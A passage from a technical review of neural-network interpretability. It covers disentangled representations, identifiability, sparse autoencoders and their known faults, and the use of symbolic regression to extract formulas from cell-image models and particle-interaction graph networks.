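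Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on images of a blob in different places. The ordinary VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four latent units, and small changes in a unit sometimes made the blob jump. The β-VAE, with $\beta=150$, used two units, and the blob moved smoothly. In another experiment, they supplied the true factors of simple shapes and slowly raised the amount of information that could pass through. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

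The loss has no term for factors, so it isn't obvious why latent units should line up with them. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to the encoder adding noise to each latent unit separately, which is done for computational convenience. The idealised VAE objective has the same value however one rotates the latent space, but adding noise this way breaks the symmetry.

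Suppose position changes an image by 10 per unit and size changes it by 1, in perpendicular directions in pixel space. If each latent unit carries one factor, the network can add a little noise to position and more to size. If the latent axes lie at 45 degrees to the factors, each latent unit changes the image by $\sqrt{(10^2+1^2)/2}\approx7.1$, so neither can tolerate much noise. For the same amount of encoded information and the best choice of noise levels, the noise damages the reconstruction about five times as much as when each unit carries one factor.

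If both factors change the image by 10, the damage is the same at every angle. This is true of the horizontal and vertical position of a round blob, so the noise doesn't favor those axes over any others. The mechanism resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions at right angles along which the data vary most. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) proves that linear VAEs perform PCA and reports that nonlinear ones are more sensitive to local variance. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) examines a linear model in which changing $\beta$ didn't alter the directions. Alignment therefore depends on whether the factors people care about happen to differ in how much they change the pixels.

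### Why unlabelled data cannot choose the axes

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions. Any independent factors with a joint density can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new factors that have exactly the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on every old one. A generator that receives the new factors and first undoes the recombination produces the same data as the original generator. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the two generators, so the representation it learns must be entangled relative to the factors of at least one of them.

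A rotation can mix two independent standard normal factors without changing their joint distribution. Their joint density is proportional to $\exp\big(-(g_1^2+g_2^2)/2\big)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin.

Other distributions need an extra step. If two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a normal distribution by matching ranks, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. The factors (0.9, 0.5) become (0.82, 0.82), and (0.9, 0.9) become (0.5, 0.97). The new factors are also independent and uniform, but changing only the second original factor changed both new ones. This recombination is nonlinear. If the generator can mix factors only linearly, independent component analysis (ICA) recovers them, as long as at most one is normally distributed.

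The theorem leaves open whether methods might succeed on real data, which are not arbitrary. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six VAE-based methods with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on seven image datasets, and scored them with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

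Choosing a good model without labels was just as hard. Reconstruction error and similar scores did not reliably identify one. Settings that had scored best elsewhere did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and measure were the same, but in only 54.9% when both could differ. The penalties made the random draws less correlated, but for most methods they unintentionally made the means more correlated, and researchers normally use the means as the representation.

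*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that better disentanglement scores did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. The researchers cautioned that their models often failed to disentangle, and they did not test whether disentangling makes a network easier to interpret. The scores are also open to question because the measures differ systematically in what they count as disentangled.

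### What makes the factors identifiable

Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering. Auxiliary labels can make factors identifiable even if they don't name them. For example, suppose the code is rotated, with $h_1=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ and $h_2=(u+v)/\sqrt2$, and that $u$ has variance 4 and $v$ has variance 1 in daytime images, with the variances swapped at night. With equally many images of each kind, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are uncorrelated overall, but their covariance is $(4-1)/2=1.5$ by day and −1.5 by night. Only the rotation that separates $u$ from $v$ gives uncorrelated units in both groups. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), auxiliary variables resolve the identifiability problem for nonlinear mixtures.

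The order of the data can also help separate $u$ from $v$. If $u$ changes slowly and $v$ changes quickly, a rotated unit mixes the slow and fast changes. *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) refers to identifiability results that use these temporal patterns.

Interventions are more direct, because moving one object and leaving the rest of the scene alone produces two images that differ in one factor. A unit that responds to several kinds of intervention must mix factors. Locatello and colleagues named interaction as a promising setting, along with time and grouped examples.

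Sparsity can also help if it means that each factor affects only some of the measurements. If $u$ changes only the left half of an image and $v$ only the right half, a rotated factor would change both halves, so the description with the fewest connections between factors and measurements has the right axes. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Zheng, Ng and Zhang on sparsity as a route to identifiability in nonlinear ICA.

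*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that factors can be recovered without labels if different factors always change the observation in directions at right angles and at most one factor is normally distributed. The right-angle condition leaves only one unknown rotation, the same everywhere, and the non-normal distributions then determine that rotation, as in linear ICA. Noise in a VAE's latent units encourages a similar right-angle arrangement, which may help explain why beta-VAEs sometimes succeed, but the proof requires the data themselves to meet the condition. Height and weight probably violate it, since both change a person's outline and so affect many of the same pixels.

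Paired views of the same factors, such as two photographs of one scene, can also help recover those factors. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves that, for certain distributions, nonlinear CCA, which looks for what the views share, recovers the factors up to an affine map. Each output is then a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant. This removes the nonlinear distortion, but the method could still return the sum and difference of two concepts instead of the concepts themselves. A further step, such as linear ICA, would have to separate the concepts.

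### From cell images to a formula

In 2024 Soelistyo and Lowe, in *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*, combined disentangling with symbolic regression. Their task was to distinguish two stages in a cell's life from microscope images. In interphase, the chromatin (DNA packed with proteins) spreads through the nucleus. In metaphase, it lines up sharply before the cell divides. They worked in four steps:

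1. They trained a β-TCVAE, a beta-VAE variant that penalises information shared between latent units, on about 2.1 million images. It had 32 latent units.
2. They varied each latent unit and looked at the decoded images. Two units tracked the size of the central cell's chromatin ($z_3$ and $z_{29}$) and two tracked its elongation ($z_{17}$ and $z_{21}$). Others followed the cell's position or its neighbours.
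3. They trained classifiers on the latent units while pruning most of the connections. All ten classifiers kept exactly the four units that describe the central cell's shape and size.
4. They ran PySR on those four units.

The formula they preferred assigns a cell to metaphase if

$$z_{29}\,(z_{17}^2+z_{21}^2)-e^{e^{z_3}}\ge 0$$

Higher $z_{29}$ and lower $z_3$ mean smaller chromatin, so the formula picks out cells with small, elongated chromatin, as biologists would expect. The last term is about 1.4 at $z_3=-1$ but about 15 at $z_3=1$, which almost rules out metaphase for large cells.

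Each elongation unit is sensitive to the cell's orientation, while the sum of squares $z_{17}^2+z_{21}^2$ treats both units equally. Disentangling therefore left a small population code. The search recovered elongation because it took both units as input, and a formula for either unit alone would have missed it.

The table compares the average accuracy of ten models of each kind.

| Features | Classifier | Nodes in the classifier | Accuracy |
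|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary image network | dense | 9,697 | 99.7% |
| latent units | dense | 8,641 | 99.0% |
| latent units | pruned | about 180 | 97.0% |
| latent units | formula | about 17 | 97.4% |

Soelistyo and Lowe emphasise that the formulas keep about 98% of the accuracy, but the error rate rises from 0.3% for the ordinary network to 2.6%, almost nine times as high. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the cell's surroundings, a shortcut the formulas don't use. Changing only the latent units that describe the background could reverse the dense classifier's decision. Dividing cells tend to be large and push their neighbours away, so the surroundings help predict the stage even though they aren't part of it.

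The supplement to *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning* lists 20 formulas from the search, all with similar accuracy. Ten were fitted to the true labels and are 97.3 to 97.8% accurate. All of these multiply elongation by a term for size. The other ten were fitted to the outputs of the pruned networks and are 96.9 to 97.4% accurate. Most of these add elongation and size instead. Despite the similar accuracy, the formulas can classify the same cell differently. The preferred formula never assigns a perfectly round cell to metaphase, whereas most of the additive ones do if the chromatin is small enough. The preferred formula was fitted to the labels, so it describes the cells and not how any of the trained classifiers works.

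Soelistyo and Lowe made many of the important choices themselves. They judged by eye what the latent units meant, chose the loss and the allowed operations, penalized sines, exponentials and logarithms more heavily, capped the formulas' complexity at 20, and selected the final formula. The encoder remains a black box. When they supplied a blank image, every formula they checked returned interphase. They could explain this from the latent values, but not why the encoder had produced those values.

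### Single neurons in the face area

Face-selective neurons, described earlier as having close to a rotated code, may align with meaningful axes better than that description suggests. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed recordings of 159 neurons in two macaques that had viewed 2,100 faces. They trained beta-VAEs on mirror images of the same faces and predicted each neuron's response from the latent units. Their alignment score is high if the prediction relies mostly on one latent unit.

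The beta-VAEs aligned with the neurons about as well as small subsets of the neurons aligned with the whole population. They aligned better than ordinary VAEs, PCA, ICA, networks trained to classify faces and a hand-built face model. Random codes with matching sparsity scored lower, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the result. Alignment fell sharply when the researchers replaced the neurons with random weighted averages of them, which is the strongest evidence that the match concerns individual neurons and not just the space they span. Across 400 beta-VAEs, alignment had a correlation of 0.96 with a label-free measure of disentanglement.

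The researchers then used 12 neurons, each matched to one latent unit, to reconstruct faces that were not in the network's training data. The same task took 27 neurons with an ordinary VAE and 30 with a plain autoencoder.

The match covers only part of the code. A single latent unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the hand-built model together for only about 10% of the neurons. The meanings of the latent units were not obvious either. When 300 people chose a label for each of 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32.1% chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) found that raters could interpret most latent units of a similar model, and that the model also predicted human brain scans well. But a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so it can't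 show what any single one encodes.

### Energy as a reason to separate factors

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proposed that brains separate factors to save energy. Firing rates can't be negative, so a neuron that represents values above and below average needs a baseline rate. Suppose two independent factors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each range uniformly from −1 to 1. A neuron that follows $e_1$ needs a baseline of 1. A neuron that computes $0.8e_1-0.6e_2$ has the same variance but needs a baseline of 1.4, because both terms can reach their lowest values together. The mean squared activity, which is the variance plus the square of the baseline, is 1.33 for the first neuron and 2.29 for the second.

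Simulated networks separated the factors when their activity had to be nonnegative and both activity and large weights were penalised. Dropping any one of these constraints left the factors mixed, and a sparsity penalty did not have the same effect.

The theory has since needed two corrections. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted an error, Whittington and colleagues added to one of their theorems the assumption that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors, because the theorem is false without it. Their counterexample has four neurons, which carry the positive and negative parts of $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. Every neuron mixes the two factors, yet the total energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code. Four neurons that carried the positive and negative parts of $e_1$ and $e_2$ would also use 2/3, so minimizing energy favors neither code here. For nonlinear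 networks, the support for the theory comes from simulations.

The other correction is that independence matters less than whether the factors can take their extreme values in every combination, even if some combinations are rare, as Dorrell and colleagues showed. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each have a minimum of −1, and a neuron adds them. If both can be at their minimum together, the neuron needs a baseline of 2. The energy this baseline uses is its square, 4, compared with a total of 2 for two separate neurons. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's baseline uses only 1.44, so mixing saves energy. In one of their tests, removing a single data point switched the best code from separate to mixed. However, they assumed perfect reconstruction, and very rare points don't affect the code of a network that tolerates some error.

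A brain could save energy by mixing height and weight if very short, heavy people and very tall, light people never appeared. A correlation between height and weight would not by itself force the brain to mix them.

The revised theory also fits a puzzling difference between two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Rewards distorted the cells' firing patterns in one experiment, while in the other the patterns rotated but still represented only space. Reward and place were related in both experiments, so independence can't explain the difference. But the first experiment kept the possible reward sites fixed for a day, which made some combinations of place and reward impossible, while the second allowed all of them.

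Dorrell and colleagues also warn that some neurons may look mixed only because the experimenter's list of factors is incomplete. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed one object. The units for the third object appeared to respond to both of the others when an observer knew about only those two.

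## Sparse autoencoders as a replacement for units

Disentangling has to happen during a network's training, and a network with one unit per concept can't hold more concepts than units. A sparse autoencoder avoids both restrictions. Investigators train it on the activity of a finished network, and it rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a list, which can contain more directions than the layer has units. If the directions match the features that the layer stores, investigators can study them one at a time, as they had hoped to do with units. Papers usually call the items on the list "features", which assumes that they match, so "entries" is a more neutral term.

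### Encoder, decoder and penalty

Let $h$ be a layer's activity vector. The encoder computes an activity for each entry:

$$f_i=\max(0,\ e_i\cdot h+b_i)$$

The decoder then adds up the entries' directions $d_i$ in proportion to those activities:

$$\hat h=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to minimise the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

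The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most entries to zero for any given input. The factor $\|d_i\|$ is needed because, without it, halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty also makes activities too small. If an entry of length one should have activity $a$ but has activity $f$, the loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. Newer designs limit how many entries are active instead of how strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes three. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activities for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold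 for each entry and leaves activities above it unchanged.

### Three features from two units

The earlier example of superposition stored three features in two units, along directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. An autoencoder with three entries must learn these directions from the activity alone. The table compares the correct list of directions with one rotated by 60 degrees, and gives the smallest total activity that reconstructs each case exactly.

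| Active features, each with value 1 | Activity of the two units | Correct list | Rotated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | one entry, total 1 | two entries, total 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | two entries, total 2 | one entry, total 1 |

Both lists can reconstruct everything, so only the penalty can distinguish them. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, the average total is 0.030 with the correct list and 0.059 with the rotated one. Every other rotation also has a higher total than the correct list. But if the features occur in pairs more often than alone, the rotated list has the lower total, because each of its entries stands for a pair.

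Even the correct list doesn't guarantee correct activities. Entry 1 should have activity 1 when feature 1 is on alone and when it is on with feature 2 or feature 3. The inputs in these cases are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866). An encoder that takes one weighted sum can give the same value at all three points only if its weights are zero, but then entry 1 would be active for every input. A decoder that searches for the smallest total activity recovers all the single features and pairs.

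### When recovery is guaranteed

Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, supplies guarantees for a list that is already known. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between two different directions of length one. Without noise, the search for the smallest total activity recovers every combination of fewer than

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

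features. In the example $\mu$ is 0.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature. (Pairs work too, but only because the values can't be negative.) The coherence of $n$ directions in $d$ units can't fall below a limit that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use in their own proofs:

$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

When 10,000 units represent a million features, the largest overlap (absolute cosine similarity) between any two feature directions is at least about 0.01. The recovery guarantee based on this overlap therefore covers at most 50 active features. Random combinations of features are easier to recover, as the earlier results on superposition showed.

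A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the list of directions, and uniqueness theorems exist for this problem too. They assume that the data is noiseless, that each example has at most $k$ active features, that no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions produce the same activations, and that there are enough examples of the different combinations. Under these assumptions, any list of the same length that reproduces every example using at most $k$ directions is the true list, up to order and scale. But nobody knows the right length or $k$ for a real network, and the theorems don't guarantee that training will find the list.

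Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known features from artificial data. They stored 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and set each autoencoder to the correct number of features and the correct average number active. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), yet their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed in training.

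When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The test is hard because the coherence guarantee would end at five active features even for the most evenly spread directions. Still, it shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the correct features.

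### Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known application, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial language model from Anthropic. The lists had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the shortest list, 2% of entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the longest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live entries.

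To check the labels of four entries, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages per entry from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Passages that activated an entry strongly almost always matched its label, while those that activated it weakly matched less often. The researchers chose these four entries for their simple meanings, but they also compared 100 random entries with 100 random units and found the entries easier to explain. Most entries also didn't closely track any single unit in the earlier layers. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any of those units.

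These ratings show how often the concept is present when the entry is active, but not how often the entry is active when the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found much harder to measure.

They also changed entries' activities while the model was running, which is called steering. When they set the bridge entry to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another entry was active for bugs in several programming languages but not for spelling mistakes in English. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict the output that faulty code would have had without the bug. A third entry responded to functions that add. Raising it while the model read a function that multiplies made the model give 3 as the result for 1 and 2. Steering is better evidence than a label because it tests how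 an entry affects the output, although activities several times the normal maximum may have effects that ordinary ones don't.

Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has. The model could list every London borough, but their largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. To include a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder would probably need about a billion live features. Finding every feature this way would take much more computing power than training the model did. They also had no independent measure of success, since the training loss is only a proxy for interpretability. And they suspected that the model spreads some features over several layers.

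### Entries that absorb, split and combine

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an entry in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active for most words starting with S but not for "short". An entry specific to "short" was active instead. That entry's direction contained a small component of "starts with S", and the entry was active enough to make up for the component's small size. Removing the component eliminated the entry's effect on the model's spelling of the word.

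The sparsity penalty explains this behaviour, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. Suppose a general feature and a specific one have perpendicular directions of length one, and the general feature is always on when the specific one is. When both are on, representing them with two separate entries takes a total activity of 2. A single entry along the combined direction takes only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and reconstructs the activity just as well, provided the general entry is off. In a simulation with four features, the autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one, the entry for the specific feature absorbed the general feature.

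Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that others had published, and it was more common in longer and sparser lists. They consider their measure an underestimate because it counts only cases where the general entry is completely inactive and one other entry clearly takes over. The exceptions are hard to notice because researchers usually label an entry by looking at inputs where it is active.

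Splitting is less harmful. One autoencoder had separate entries for words that start with a capital L and with a small l, and either level of detail could be useful. But splitting makes it unclear which list is the right one. Leask and colleagues looked for a canonical list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with lists of 768 to 98,304 entries. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-shortest list, 657 had no close match in the shortest. Adding such entries to the shorter list tended to improve its reconstructions, so the shorter list was incomplete.

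Longer lists had a different fault, which was that many of their entries could be divided further. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 entries, and it rewrote each one as a combination of about four simpler directions. The parts of the entry for Einstein, for example, included directions for science, famous people and Germany. A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time. The decomposition is rough, since the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

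The sparsity penalty can directly cause concepts to be combined, as in the three-feature example when pairs are common. If a list has an entry for every combination of colour and shape, such as "blue square", it needs only one active entry per object instead of two. A longer list can therefore be sparser but further from the underlying concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the list length to suit the task.

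### Different lists from the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries of two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 entries each shared 42% of them. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two autoencoders with 131,000 entries each shared only 30%.

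Many of the unshared entries had good verbal explanations, so a clear label doesn't mean that another run would find the same entry. The overlap was greater with shorter lists and longer training, and when the original activity penalty was used instead of TopK. This complicates the choice of method, because TopK did best on the artificial data.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing unstable features barely changed the reconstructions or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns, such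 as word fragments.

As a group, the unstable entries still occupied roughly the same subspace in each run, and only the directions within it changed. A formula for one unstable entry would therefore be about as arbitrary as a formula for one unit of a rotated code, so it is better to interpret the whole subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled entries from several runs and started new autoencoders from the most reproducible ones, which made the lists more stable with little or no loss of accuracy. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

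### Scores that random networks can match

A list might be reproducible and easy to label without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 sampled entries per autoencoder, then used it to predict where the entry was active. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models. A control in which each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance.

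This is probably because text itself is sparse. Even a random network produces similar activity whenever the same word appears, so an entry for that word is easy to find and label. But entries from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while entries from random models responded to only one or a few, so the result casts more doubt on the score than on the entries.

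Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using the entries to edit the model's knowledge.

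The third version is only partly random, because training can change its directions substantially. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely fixed directions are a stricter test, although the encoder can still learn when to use them.

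Sparse autoencoders can also be judged by their usefulness. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder entries with simple probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a layer's activity. The comparison used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline had been on a front page. When data was scarce or unbalanced, an investigator who picked the best method on validation data did no better on average with entries as an extra option. In direct comparisons, simple probes did better than entries with wrong labels and when the test data differed from the training data. One entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was not active for its French translation.

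An earlier report that sparse autoencoder entries had an advantage relied on weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined activity from all the tokens in a passage, the entries beat a simple probe on 19.6% of datasets, but using a better probe reduced this to 8.7%. The entries also exposed mislabelled sentences in a standard grammar dataset, but a simple probe found them too.

These tests all start with a concept and labelled examples, which gives probes an advantage. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even the network's true features might help a classifier only slightly. Their results weaken the claim that entries are better detectors, but the entries may still be useful for exploration.

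### The position in late 2026

Newer designs have reduced particular faults but have not removed the general problem. JumpReLU and the TopK family avoid the artificially low activities. Matryoshka autoencoders put general entries before specific ones by requiring several initial portions of the list, each longer than the last, to reconstruct the activity on their own. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones were only slightly better at detecting concepts, and the difference was not statistically significant. Transcoders, a related method, predict the output of part of a layer from its input instead of reconstructing the activity at one point.

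Two recent surveys treat sparse autoencoders as established tools with unsolved problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists dead and duplicate entries, absorption, splitting and dependence on random initialisation among the method's failure modes. Shi and colleagues conclude that entries are useful for detection and steering in particular settings, and that a claim about how the network computes needs an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. By that standard, some individual entries are well supported, but no complete list of entries is.

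### From entries to formulas

Sparse autoencoders suit symbolic regression because each entry has one activity per input, as a unit does. In the earlier two-unit example, the activities were $h_1=x_1x_2+x_3$ and $h_2=x_1x_2-x_3$. Suppose $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$ are never negative and are rarely nonzero at the same time. When $x_1x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$, the activity is (1, 1). An entry along that diagonal can reconstruct it with a total activity of 1.41, while entries along the two unit axes need 2. The penalty therefore favours one entry for $x_1x_2$ and one for $x_3$, and a formula search on each would isolate a single concept.

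The example depends on the concepts being absent most of the time. Distance, energy and similar quantities are nonzero for almost every input, so sparsity does little to identify their axes. Sparse autoencoders are therefore better suited to concepts that are either present or absent than to the continuous quantities for which short formulas are most useful. Some quantities also need several entries together. In GPT-2, for example, a group of entries represents the days of the week as points around a circle.

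The experiments above describe entries in words, and none fits a formula to one. In a language model, it isn't clear which variables a formula would use, because the input is a sequence of tokens rather than a few measured quantities. Claude 3 Sonnet's addition entry comes closest to mathematics, but it indicates that a function adds and doesn't encode the sum. Because of absorption, a correct formula for the "starts with S" entry would have to include the exception for "short" and any others like it. Finding formulas for 12 million live entries would also take a single computer about 23 years at one minute per search.

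Even a perfect formula for every entry would describe only the reconstruction $\hat h$. The remainder, $h-\hat h$, has no label or formula, and in Claude 3 Sonnet it could account for as much as 35% of the variance. Using a longer list shrinks the remainder slowly. In the GPT-2 autoencoders of Leask and colleagues, a list 128 times as long cut the squared error by only 58%.

The size of the remainder doesn't show how much it matters, since later layers may rely on a small part of the activity. Leask and colleagues therefore also fed the reconstructions back into the model. The longest list preserved 98% of the predictive performance that the model would lose if the layer's activity were set to zero. This measure is lenient, because zeroing the activity harms performance so much that the missing 2% could still be a noticeable loss. There may also be some of the remainder that no list can capture.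 Engels and colleagues, cited by Chanin and colleagues, found that part of the error does not break down into linear directions.

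## Narrow layers before symbolic regression

For physical quantities such as forces, which are rarely zero, researchers have had more success with narrow layers than with the long lists of features that sparse autoencoders produce. They make a layer narrow during training so that symbolic regression has only a few units to describe. In the best-known demonstration, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) recovered force laws from a network trained only to predict accelerations.

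### Messages between particles

The researchers simulated groups of four or eight particles that acted on one another according to a known law, such as gravity or the pull of a spring. They then trained a graph network, which treats the particles as connected nodes, to predict each particle's acceleration. The network has two parts:

1. The message function $\phi^e$ takes the properties of two particles (including position, mass and charge) and returns a list of numbers, the message from one to the other.
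2. The node function $\phi^v$ takes one particle's properties and the sum of the messages it receives, and returns its acceleration.

If $\mathbf v_i$ lists the properties of particle $i$, the predicted acceleration is

$$\hat{\mathbf a}_i=\phi^v\Big(\mathbf v_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\phi^e(\mathbf v_i,\mathbf v_j)\Big)$$

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration. But the training data contain no forces, so a message could be any list of numbers from which the node function can compute the acceleration.

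After training, the researchers recorded the most variable component of the messages for 5,000 pairs of particles and searched for a formula that fitted it. They mostly used Eureqa, an older evolutionary program similar to PySR. To help the search, they supplied the displacements $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ and the distance $r$ as ready-made variables.

### Searching for two formulas separately

Dividing the network into parts makes the search much cheaper. Cranmer and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity $z$ that depends on 100 items, each described by five numbers:

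$$z=f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100}g(\mathbf x_j)\Big),\qquad g(\mathbf x)=e^{x_3}+\cos(2x_1),\qquad f(y)=y^2$$

If the data include only $z$ and the inputs, symbolic regression has to search for $f$ and $g$ together, because it can't score a candidate for one without a candidate for the other. With $10^9$ candidates for each, there are $10^{18}$ pairs. A neural network with the same structure can learn both functions first, and its intermediate values then provide the data to search for each function separately. The two separate searches cover only $2\times10^9$ candidates in total. At a million candidates per second, that takes about half an hour instead of 32,000 years.

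Splitting the problem into two functions saves work only if the layer between them is narrow. If $g$ returned 100 numbers, the investigator would need 100 formulas for it, and $f$ would have 100 input variables. The network's structure must also suit the problem. The graph network's design assumes that particles interact in pairs and that the effects add up. When the researchers ran Eureqa on the data for six particles without a network, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

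### Why the messages become forces

A message with the right number of components has to be a transformed version of the force, at least in an ideal network. Let $\mathbf f_k$ be the force from neighbour $k$ and $\mathbf e_k$ its message. Ignore mass, so that the acceleration equals the total force, and assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour at a time,

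$$\phi^v(\mathbf v,\mathbf e_1)=\mathbf f_1,\qquad \phi^v(\mathbf v,\mathbf e_2)=\mathbf f_2$$

With both neighbours present, the messages add up and so do the forces:

$$\phi^v(\mathbf v,\mathbf e_1+\mathbf e_2)=\mathbf f_1+\mathbf f_2=\phi^v(\mathbf v,\mathbf e_1)+\phi^v(\mathbf v,\mathbf e_2)$$

A continuous function with this property is linear, so $\phi^v(\mathbf v,\mathbf e)=A(\mathbf v)\,\mathbf e$ for some matrix $A(\mathbf v)$. Forces can point in any direction, so the matrix must be able to produce every direction. If the message has as many components as the force, the matrix is square and therefore has an inverse:

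$$\mathbf e_k=A(\mathbf v)^{-1}\,\mathbf f_k$$

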